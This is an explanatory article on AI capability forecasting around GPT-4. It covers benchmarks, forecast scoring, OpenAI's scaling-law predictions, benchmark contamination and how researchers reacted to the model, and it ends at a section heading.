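# GPT-4 and the track record of AI capability forecasts

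## GPT-4, benchmarks and how forecasts are scored

GPT-4 is a language model, a program that continues text and answers questions. The company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. It accepts text and images and produces text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while OpenAI's previous model had scored in the bottom tenth. Current models are far more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading models now beat PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

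Writers on AI often cite GPT-4 as an advance that forecasters failed to predict. In *Language models surprised us* (Planned Obsolescence, 2023), Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper argued that the progress of 2022 and 2023 surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters (generalists picked for their record of accurate predictions) and most other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends this claim to AI capabilities in general over more than a decade. A stronger version of the claim is that GPT-4 surprised OpenAI, the company that built it.

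In *GPT-4*, the post that launched the model, OpenAI wrote that it was "constantly discovering new and exciting tasks" the model could handle. The same post calls GPT-4 the first large model whose training performance OpenAI could predict accurately ahead of time. The two statements are compatible because the first is about which tasks the model can handle and the second is about its training performance. Much of the argument about GPT-4 comes from conflating them.

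### Language models and the release dates

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text, a task that Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares to autocomplete. The network takes in a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next word would get a higher probability in similar contexts. After training on enough text, the network can also answer questions, write essays and produce code, because it can do each of these by continuing a text.

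Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. According to Bowman, GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, used roughly 20,000 times as much training compute as the first GPT, and the two had almost the same design. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate loss to training compute, and these made OpenAI's advance prediction possible.

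After this first and most expensive stage, developers usually train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing them. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), as a model with 175 billion parameters that could pick up a task from a few examples in its input. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" (OpenAI, 2022). The survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023) explains that it was a version of GPT-3.5 with further training for conversation. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT.

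OpenAI's staff saw the models in a different order from the public. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reported that the company spent about six months on further training after the first stage of GPT-4's training ended. Since GPT-4 was released in March 2023, OpenAI must have had the basic model by about September 2022, before the public had ChatGPT.

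### MMLU and MATH

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. Much of the record on forecasting concerns two benchmarks, both from a group around Dan Hendrycks at Berkeley.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. One of the easier questions asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 as choices. (The answer is 76, because both ends count.) To test a model, the researchers showed it up to five solved examples and then the question, and took the letter to which it gave the highest probability as its answer.

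Blind guessing among four options earns 25%. Crowd workers with no special training got 34.5%, and the largest GPT-3 got 43.9%. The researchers estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human test takers where exam data existed and an educated guess where it didn't. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, which is close to the expert figure, but that figure is only a rough estimate.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The model has to produce the final answer itself, which leaves little room for guessing. In one sample problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can pick. He can take two yellows, which is one pair, or two different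 colours out of four, which makes six more, so the answer is 7. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, allowing for harmless differences in notation (such as 0.5 for 1/2), and marks it right or wrong, so good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer scores zero.

The models of early 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. For comparison, the researchers gave twenty of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. With only six people and twenty problems, the comparison is rough, and the researchers presented it as such.

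Benchmark questions can leak into the text on which a model trains. OpenAI found that parts of one well-known benchmark had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and dropped that benchmark from its reported results. Any forecast of a benchmark score is therefore a prediction about leaks and the testing method as well as the model's ability.

### What makes a forecast checkable

The forecast "AI will soon be good at mathematics" cannot turn out false, because "good" and "soon" are undefined. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues write in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that forecast targets need to be well specified and open to unambiguous evaluation. They judged most earlier attempts to forecast AI ineffective, and suspected this was because forecasters had mostly tried to predict machine intelligence in general, for which no measure exists. Their counterexample is a chess forecast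 from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997.

The chess forecast had a quantity and a date. A fully checkable forecast also has a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible results, and a resolution rule, fixed in advance, for deciding the outcome. For a MATH forecast, the rule might use the highest accuracy reported in any paper made public by 30 June. It would also have to specify whether the model may use a calculator and who decides disputes. Otherwise, a result might satisfy one reading of the question and fail another.

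Suppose a forecaster predicts what the best score on some test will be at the end of next year. Her median is 50%, meaning she thinks the result is as likely to be above 50% as below it. Her 5th percentile is 40% and her 95th is 65%, so she sees a one-in-twenty chance of a result below 40% and the same chance of one above 65%. The range from 40% to 65% is her 90% credible interval. A true score of 70% would fall outside it.

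That alone doesn't make her a bad forecaster, since she expected to miss one time in ten. The test is calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Over many questions, events she gives a 90% chance should happen about nine times in ten, and about half of all results should land above her medians. The questions also need to be somewhat independent. If one new model settles ten questions at once, ten misses may amount to little more than one mistake. Calibration can also be measured in language models. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence on an MMLU subject could differ from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points.

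Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. For example, someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but has told us nothing. Forecasting tournaments therefore often use the Brier score, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines for yes-or-no questions as (f − o)², where f is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.9² = 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

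Squaring the errors gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50%. Whatever probability she believes, reporting it gives her the lowest, and therefore best, expected score.

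### Surprise in bits

With forecasts in this form, surprise can be measured by the probability that an earlier forecast gave to what happened. The lower the probability, the larger the surprise, which is usually expressed in bits. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and each further bit halves the probability, so an outcome given 25% carries 2 bits, one given 12.5% carries 3, and one given 1% carries about 6.6. In general, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Bits from independent events add up, so two independent 12.5% outcomes carry 6 bits together, equivalent to one chance in 64.

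For a numerical result like a test score, the natural probability to use is the one the forecaster gave to a result at least that extreme. The forecaster above gave a 5% chance to scores over 65%, so a score of 70% carries at least 4.3 bits for her. For a forecaster with a median of 70%, the same score would have carried 1 bit, as any result at the forecaster's median does on this measure. A claim that GPT-4 "surprised the field" is therefore incomplete unless it cites someone's earlier forecast.

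Measuring surprise in bits also distinguishes between confident errors that receive similar Brier scores. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the surprise is 3.3 bits and the Brier score is 0.81. If the forecast was 99.9%, the surprise is about 10 bits, but the Brier score rises only to just under 1. Developers of language models routinely use the same calculation, because loss is normally the average surprise at each next piece of text, given the probabilities that the model assigned.

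### Surprise at scores, at abilities and at popularity

Bits are a good measure of surprise at a benchmark score. MMLU and MATH existed before GPT-4, and some people had recorded probability distributions for future scores on them, so anyone can look up how much probability a given forecast assigned to the actual result. The main limit is that few researchers made such forecasts. Cotra and Piper concede that machine learning researchers rarely register predictions. As a result, much of the evidence that they were surprised comes from recollection. A scientist who reports in 2023 that she hadn't expected such a result is probably telling the truth, but nobody can check her report against a recorded probability.

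Surprise at what a model can do in use is harder to pin down, because often nobody had asked beforehand whether it could. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, recalled that GPT-3 learned during training to speak Italian and write Python, which its makers hadn't anticipated. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a press report that they found out from a user's tweet that it could build websites in JavaScript. Bowman adds that researchers discovered GPT-3's ability to reason through hard problems in written steps only several months after its broad public release. He likens investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because the laboratory can be confident of getting valuable new abilities without knowing which ones.

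Some of these discoveries involved existing models. Models got sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as an example of an ability appearing suddenly while overall performance improves steadily, and adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. Brier scores can't settle that question for GPT-3 because there were no forecasts to score.

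The real shock was the public's reception of ChatGPT. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some OpenAI employees had expected a chatbot on a two-year-old model to seem boring. Others ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to one employee quoted in Willison (2023), and OpenAI's president announced a million within five days. Later counts vary widely. Two people with knowledge of the figures gave Khaleej Times more than 30 million users after two months, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million in January. OpenAI's staff knew the technology very well but misjudged demand for it, and that mistake tells us next to nothing about whether anyone can forecast what models will be able to do.

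Public expectations for GPT-4, by contrast, were high. Kahn wrote the day after its release that ChatGPT had taken almost everyone by surprise, but that people who follow AI had been expecting GPT-4 for at least a year, amid wild speculation about what it would be. In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to lower expectations, telling an interviewer, "People are begging to be disappointed and they will be." OpenAI had finished the first stage of GPT-4's training some months earlier.

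## What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4 and what surprised it

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance because it could not tune a model that large through repeated training runs, as engineers can with a small one. It had to settle the details on small models and hope that they carried over. OpenAI spent two years rebuilding its training software and trained GPT-3.5 as a test run, which exposed some bugs. The forecasts were a further check, since a result far from the predicted value would probably have meant a fault in the training system.

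### The loss forecast

The first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss, its average error at predicting text. As OpenAI describes in the technical report, its researchers trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than 1/10,000 of its compute, and fitted a scaling law to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the final loss of a model trained with that much compute. The researchers choose a, b and c to fit the curve to the small models' losses. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the lowest loss possible, which is above zero because no model could predict some parts of a text, such as the name a programmer happens to give a variable.

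The floor matters a good deal in a long extrapolation. Suppose the floor is 1, a small model has a loss of 3, and each hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and the floor. A model with 100 times the compute then has a loss of 2, and one with 10,000 times the compute has a loss of 1.5. A forecaster who ignored the floor would see the loss fall by a third, from 3 to 2, and expect it to fall by another third, to 1.33.

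OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data so GPT-4 couldn't have memorised it. OpenAI predicted the final loss shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's partial results. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", according to the report, which shows the result in a plot but gives no figure for the error.

That success wasn't guaranteed, because a curve that fits small models can stop fitting at any point. Gwern recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that many people had expected diminishing returns from an increase in size as large as GPT-3's, and he was himself surprised when they didn't appear.

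Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which abilities the model will have. The day after GPT-4's release, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained how loss and abilities are connected to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA. In the transcript, Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. A model that can predict that name must have followed the plot. This is a good explanation of why abilities improve as loss falls. But the name is one word in a whole novel, so learning to work it out would barely change the model's average error.

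GPT-4's exam results were uneven in this way. Besides improving sharply on the bar exam, it got a 4 out of 5 in AP Calculus, an American exam for advanced high-school students, up from GPT-3.5's 1. On AP English Literature, both models got a 2. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, down from GPT-3.5's 36. OpenAI published no advance prediction for any of these exams.

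The famous jump in bar exam rank also looks large partly because it is measured in percentiles. The underlying score rose 40%, from 213 to 298 out of 400, which moved the model past the roughly four-fifths of test takers who score in that range.

### The coding forecast

OpenAI's second forecast was of something that users would notice. HumanEval is a benchmark of Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The law that OpenAI fitted is:

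−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

E means the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left side measures how surprising a correct solution from the model would be. It is calculated the same way as surprise in bits, except that the examples here use natural logarithms. A model that always succeeds scores 0, and one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts scores about 6.9. The formula has no floor above zero for this score, so it implies that the pass rate approaches 100% with enough compute.

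This time the smaller models had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training started. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published plot covers the third-easiest group, which contains 23 problems according to the plot's title in one copy of OpenAI's report. GPT-4's performance on that group was very close to the prediction. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The report doesn't give the size of the miss or a reason for it.

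The hardest problems are difficult to include in the fit. If a small model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, estimating the rate takes several hundred thousand attempts. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once.

That is sensible statistics, but it excludes the cases people most want to forecast, in which small models can't do the task at all. Wei (2024) gives an example in *Intuitions on Language Models*. When asked to translate an English sentence into Spanish, two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, merely repeated the English. The next larger model, curie, translated it. A curve fitted to the first two models' results could not have predicted the third's. OpenAI expected its law to hold for all HumanEval problems, but offered this only as a hypothesis.

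OpenAI made these forecasts before the result was known, and they had a definite quantity and a scoring rule. But OpenAI published only a fitted line, with no probability distribution or interval around it, so nobody can calculate how surprising the miss on the easiest group was, in bits.

Outsiders can't rerun the exercise either, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute. The plots set GPT-4's compute to 1 instead of giving the actual figure. Ben Schmidt, an executive at Nomic AI, complained in a tweet quoted in Fortune (Kahn, 2023) that the GPT-4 paper proudly disclosed nothing about the training set.

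There is also a selection problem. OpenAI announced the forecasts only after most of them had come true, and a company has less reason to publicise a failure. Its admission about the easiest group counts a little in its favour. Forecasting across a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold gap in compute is also a demanding test, and there is no sign that OpenAI fitted the curves after seeing the results. The experiment is good evidence that the company could predict loss and one narrow coding skill, but very little evidence about anything else.

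### How a smooth law can look like a jump

Even a correct forecast of this kind can feel like a shock when the model arrives. In an invented example, the quantity on the left of the coding law is 4 for a small model and 1.5 for a model with a thousand times as much compute. Under the law, every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the quantity by the same factor, here 1.5/4 = 0.375, so the next one brings it to 1.5 × 0.375, or about 0.56.

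The typical pass rate is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the quantity, which gives 2%, 22% and 57% for the three models. The first model looks as though it can't program and the third gets most attempts right, even though the quantity in the law shrank by the same factor from each model to the next.

The jump looks sharper partly because the released models were far apart in compute. If the developer had released one at every tenfold increase, the pass rates would have climbed steadily, from roughly 2% to 6%, 12%, 22%, 34%, 46% and 57%.

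The effect is larger for longer tasks. Suppose a program needs five working functions, and each succeeds independently. The second model gets all five right about once in 1,800 attempts, and the third about once in 17. A user who cares only about the finished program would see the third model as a different kind of tool. Researchers dispute how many of the sudden abilities reported in large models are artefacts of measurement. The subtitle of Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) raises this question.

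"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which comes from averaging logarithms and is more sensitive to low values than an ordinary average. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. The law therefore doesn't predict a model's headline HumanEval score, which is an ordinary average. GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on that measure and GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

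### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI had too little data from small models to fit a curve for the hardest coding problems. Even with plenty of data, extrapolating the trend sometimes gives the wrong prediction. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which models get worse as their compute increases, and one of the winning tasks was hindsight neglect.

The task is to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and regardless of the outcome. For example, Anna takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and she wins. She was still wrong to take it, because the bet loses $89 on average. A model that judges by the outcome will say she was right. The prompt encourages this mistake because the good bets in its solved examples win and the bad ones lose, so judging by the outcome gives the right answer in all of them.

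OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extrapolated from those models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse. OpenAI presents the result as an example of its statement that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and doesn't claim to have predicted the reversal. It also notes that other researchers had recently found a similar one.

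### What the developers said surprised them

NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) confirms that Huang and Sutskever's conversation took place the day after GPT-4's launch. At the end, Huang asked which of the model's skills had "surprised even you". Sutskever's short answer was that "the level of its reliability was surprising". He said that earlier networks sometimes misunderstood a question in a silly way, and that this stopped happening with GPT-4. He also mentioned long mathematical derivations, poems in which every word starts with the same letter, and explanations of why a meme is funny.

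Sutskever's remarks are evidence that GPT-4 surprised him, even though by his own account he had trained it more than six months earlier and so had had time to get used to it. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because Huang assumed in his question that Sutskever had been surprised, and Sutskever described several of the skills mainly as "cool" and didn't say what he had expected instead.

Reliability is also a matter of degree, like the pass rate in the coding law, and an improvement from 22% to 57% would look to a user like a model that had stopped making silly mistakes. Sutskever may well have been surprised by an improvement that followed from a law his own company had fitted. Even so, he called unreliability the biggest remaining obstacle to making such models useful.

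He then said that after twenty years in the field, "the thing which I find most surprising is that it actually works". He meant that roughly the same neural network as before, only larger and trained on more data, could do all this. He was surprised by the whole history of the technology, of which GPT-4 is only the latest instance. The following month, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), an interviewer asked what had surprised him most about what the technology could do. He explained how language models work and didn't name a surprise.

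Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a more specific example in his April 2023 TED talk, *The inside story of ChatGPT's astonishing potential*. When Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked him for something he had not seen coming, Brockman answered that the model can add two 40-digit numbers. There are more such sums than atoms in the universe, so the model can't have memorised them and must have learned some general method. Yet it often fails to add a 40-digit number to a 35-digit one, which suggests that the method is only partly general. A forecaster who had correctly predicted that the model could do long addition would probably have expected it to manage the second kind of sum too.

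Brockman also said that OpenAI was "starting to really get good at" predicting emergent capabilities, citing the coding forecast, though he added that it was still early days. His claim overstates what the experiment showed, because an emergent ability is one that smaller models appear to lack, and the forecast covered only problems that the smaller models could already solve occasionally.

He also described a surprise from years before GPT-4, when a colleague trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The model learned where commas, nouns and verbs go, as one would expect, but it also learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones better than any earlier system. Brockman says this convinced OpenAI to scale the method up. By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's leaders had spent years knowingly investing in models whose abilities they couldn't fully predict, which Bowman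 called buying mystery boxes.

GPT-3 also had unexpected skills. A user discovered, for example, that it could build websites. According to remarks that Matuschak reproduces, Dario Amodei concluded from these skills that a developer must give a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. He worried that a company might build a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it.

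No scaling law would have helped predict GPT-3's ability to make websites, because a scaling law predicts results on a particular test, and nobody had thought to test for that ability. This is also the best-documented kind of surprise in the testimony, since Amodei can name the ability and explain how the company discovered it. But GPT-3 came nearly three years before GPT-4, and the surprise predates OpenAI's work on predictable scaling.

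### The surprise at ChatGPT's reception

OpenAI's staff were most emphatic about their surprise at ChatGPT's popularity. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), John Schulman, one of its developers, says he expected ChatGPT to gain a following but never this level of mainstream popularity. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal says the number of users surprised all of them. Khaleej Times reports that the company had spent the year working towards GPT-4, and that the order to release a chatbot within two weeks confused some employees.

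Altman was the most exact about the size of the error. Tech Monitor reports that he had expected ChatGPT to get about a tenth as many users and a tenth as much hype as it did. He said the step up from GPT-3 "should have been predictable", and he wanted to work out why he was "miscalibrated". The underlying model had been around for about ten months, and he had assumed someone else would build a chatbot on it.

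Sam Altman's comments imply that the technology had not surprised him. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that progress from one GPT model to the next was a "continual curve". If he had to pick one moment, he would choose ChatGPT, but for its usability, which he credited to the interface and the further training on people's ratings. "It wasn't the underlying model that mattered", he says in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

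The published forecasts cover neither of these. According to OpenAI, a model's abilities come mainly from the first stage of training, and further training doesn't improve exam results and can make them worse. A forecaster could have known GPT-3.5's loss and all its benchmark scores without expecting that millions of people would want to talk to it.

Amodei later told Ezra Klein in an interview that progress in the technology is smooth and exponential, but its effect on the public looks "very spiky", as if it came from nowhere. This is a convincing account of the public's response to ChatGPT, but it oversimplifies how abilities develop, because hindsight neglect and the JavaScript websites surprised developers who were watching the technology itself.

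### The plan to register later predictions

OpenAI ended its account of the experiment with a plan to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins". The plan covers a wider range of abilities than OpenAI's GPT-4 predictions did. It also calls for earlier registration, because OpenAI had registered the GPT-4 coding predictions only before training ended. Sutskever made a related proposal at Stanford, that rules for powerful models should include careful prediction of what the models will be able to do by the end of training.

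OpenAI's documents on GPT-4 can't show whether the company followed this plan with later models. The plan doesn't mention publication, so OpenAI could have followed it in private. For outsiders to verify this, the company would have to publish dated forecasts for named benchmarks before each training run, preferably with probabilities, and then report all the results, including failed forecasts.

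## How researchers outside OpenAI reacted to GPT-4

Most researchers first encountered GPT-4 through its test scores, including 86.4% on MMLU and a score that OpenAI reported as near the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. By then a small group of outsiders had been using the model in secret for about half a year, and much of the evidence that GPT-4 surprised experts comes from them.

### The scores

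The size of GPT-4's advance depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compared it with GPT-3.5 and with the best earlier system on each benchmark, which researchers had often built or tuned for that benchmark alone.

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | Best earlier system | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 75.2% | 86.4% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 87.3% | 92.0% |
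| HumanEval (programming) | 48.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 64.1 | 88.4 | 80.9 |

In programming, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 19 percentage points, but researchers outside OpenAI had already raised GPT-3.5's score to 65.8% by having it generate tests for its own code. On DROP, GPT-4 did worse than a specialised system. Its GSM-8K result is hard to interpret because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's training data. MMLU provides the strongest evidence of a large advance, since GPT-4 made 45% fewer errors than the best earlier system.

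The exam results were just as mixed. GPT-3.5 scored at about the 32nd percentile in the semi-final of the American biology olympiad, and GPT-4 scored at the 99th. On the LSAT, the law school entrance test, the score rose from the 40th percentile to the 88th. But both models got 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school, and 2 out of 5 on both AP English Language and AP English Literature.

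GPT-4's worst result was on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, where its rating of 392 put it below the 5th percentile. OpenAI calculated the rating by simulating ten recent contests many times, with ten attempts at each problem. In about half of the simulations, GPT-4 solved nothing and got a rating of zero, which lowered the average. Its highest rating in a single contest was about 1,300. The low average wasn't a fluke, though, because GPT-4 also solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from Leetcode, another programming site.

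OpenAI asked people to compare answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 5,214 user-submitted prompts, without telling them which model wrote which, and they preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. GPT-4 clearly did better overall, but on about three prompts in ten a typical user would have had no reason to notice an improvement.

### The bar exam percentile and leaked questions

GPT-4's bar exam result got the most attention and has held up worst. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the reported 90th percentile fits February results. Many February candidates failed the previous July, and they score lower than candidates in general. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it was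 at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

This correction seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4 was as good as a top law candidate. It has much less effect on the claim that GPT-4 had improved a lot over GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 still passed and a stronger comparison group would also lower GPT-3.5's rank.

The other doubt is whether the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI checked by removing the spaces and symbols from each question, picking three random strings of 50 characters and searching that data for them. It found no matches for the bar exam. It found matches for 39% of the LSAT questions, but when it left those out, GPT-4's estimated score rose from 163 to 169. If the model had simply memorised the answers, the score should have fallen.

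That result is reassuring, but the check is crude. It misses reworded questions and can flag questions whose answers never appeared in the training data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, found better evidence of memorisation in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023). They gave GPT-4 easy Codeforces problems from 2021. It regularly solved problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Most of GPT-4's training data ends that month, so the sudden drop suggests that it had memorised solutions to the earlier problems. This may help explain its low Codeforces rating, since OpenAI had used recent contests. It doesn't show that GPT-4 had memorised other exams.

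### Gates's biology challenge

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates isn't an AI researcher, but he had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016 and had something close to a forecast. In the *Sal Khan* episode of Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates (2023), he recalls that in June 2022 OpenAI kept showing him a model he thought of as an "idiot savant". He told the company he would pay no attention until the model could get a 5, the top grade, in AP Biology.

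Gates explained in *The Age of AI has Begun* (SHRM, 2023) that he chose a biology exam because he thought it required critical thinking as well as recall, and he wanted the model to answer questions it hadn't been specifically trained on. He expected success to take two or three years. In early September, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman brought a new model to his house, where about thirty people watched it get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. It also answered six open questions, and Gates considered the answers outstanding. He called it the most stunning demonstration he had ever seen, on a par with his first sight of the graphical interface that shaped Microsoft for the next fifteen years.

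OpenAI's figures make the 59 plausible. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 without the further training on people's ratings, the model scored 98.3% on a set of 60 AP Biology questions, which is also 59 correct answers.

But in the same report GPT-3.5 got a 4 in AP Biology, only one grade lower. OpenAI tested the version of GPT-3.5 used in ChatGPT, but the underlying model already existed when Gates issued his challenge, and exam performance comes mainly from the first stage of training. So OpenAI probably had a model one grade short of the target in June 2022. If so, Gates was wrong mostly about how good the existing technology was. Someone who had given GPT-3.5 the exam would have had good reason to expect a 5 much sooner.

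Sal Khan told Gates on the podcast that OpenAI had asked his organisation, Khan Academy, for its large library of AP Biology questions to "either evaluate or train" the model. Khan doesn't say which it did, but if OpenAI trained on them, it may not have met Gates's condition. OpenAI's report says that it did no specific training for its exams, and its check matched only 1% of the AP Biology questions to the training data. That counts in favour of the demonstration, although the report covers later tests, not the one at Gates's house.

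### Microsoft's tests

Microsoft had invested over a billion dollars in OpenAI, and its researchers also saw the model that September. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was sceptical and worried that the company was spending too much on the technology. He described the demonstration on the company's research podcast (Microsoft Research, 2023). Brockman gave the model AP Biology questions, and it chose the right answers. When he asked it to explain them, Lee noticed that it kept using the word "because" and that the causes matched the effects. Lee thought a language model could only pick up correlations. He told his colleague Eric Horvitz, "This should be impossible," and Horvitz had no explanation either.

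Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician on Lee's staff, had spent a year trying to prove that models of this type could never reason, he told Microsoft Research in 2025. At a meeting with Lee and Gates, he presented a problem that he thought no language model could solve. Gates suggested trying it on the new model, which solved it on the spot.

Bubeck and his colleagues then spent months testing GPT-4. They largely set benchmarks aside, and Bubeck explains why in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). Any public test might have been in GPT-4's training data. The model could even reproduce a code that the makers of one benchmark had hidden in their files to detect this. Exams written for people also leave out some abilities that every normal person has. A job interview, for example, doesn't test whether the candidate will remember today's work tomorrow.

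Researchers tested GPT-4 on tasks they had invented and thought nobody had put online. This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth* describes several of them. In one, they asked the models how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT suggested balancing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested putting the book at the bottom, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and laying the laptop on the eggs.

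In another test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers. The drawing was crude, with an oval body and rectangular legs, but recognisable. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had copied the code from somewhere, so the team deleted the lines for the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. They then gave the altered code to a new session of GPT-4 and asked it to add a horn, which it placed on the head.

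This is the best of the experiments because it tests whether GPT-4 had only memorised a drawing. A model that had done so would not be expected to put the horn in the right place on an altered one. In a third, weaker test, Lee asked where two men would expect to find a cat after one of them had moved it while the other was away. GPT-4 answered correctly, but the question was a version of a famous psychology puzzle, and its training data very likely included many others like it.

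The team also recorded failures. GPT-4 was terrible at noughts and crosses, and it confidently gave the wrong location for a McDonald's at Seattle airport. Bubeck's favourite example was asking it to change one digit in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, so that the total became 595. The correct change is from 3 to 4, but finding it requires trying the possibilities before answering. GPT-4 would name a digit more or less at random and then produce a justification for the wrong answer.

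Fourteen researchers described their work with GPT-4 in a paper titled "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Even Ronen Eldan, who had been certain that such models were bluffing, said he had run out of ammunition and changed his mind after long conversations with GPT-4 about mathematics.

Other researchers were less convinced. Several told This American Life that proving a system intelligent would take many experiments that nobody had yet done. One expected that training models to predict the next word would soon stop producing improvements. The paper also relied on striking examples, which show that a model can do something once but not how often it can do it. The team had tested an early version of GPT-4 that outsiders couldn't use, so nobody could repeat the experiments exactly. Even without proving that GPT-4 was intelligent, the paper is evidence that it surprised specialists,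 who watched it do tasks they had thought were beyond such a model.

### Hofstadter, Bengio, Hinton and Cotra's case

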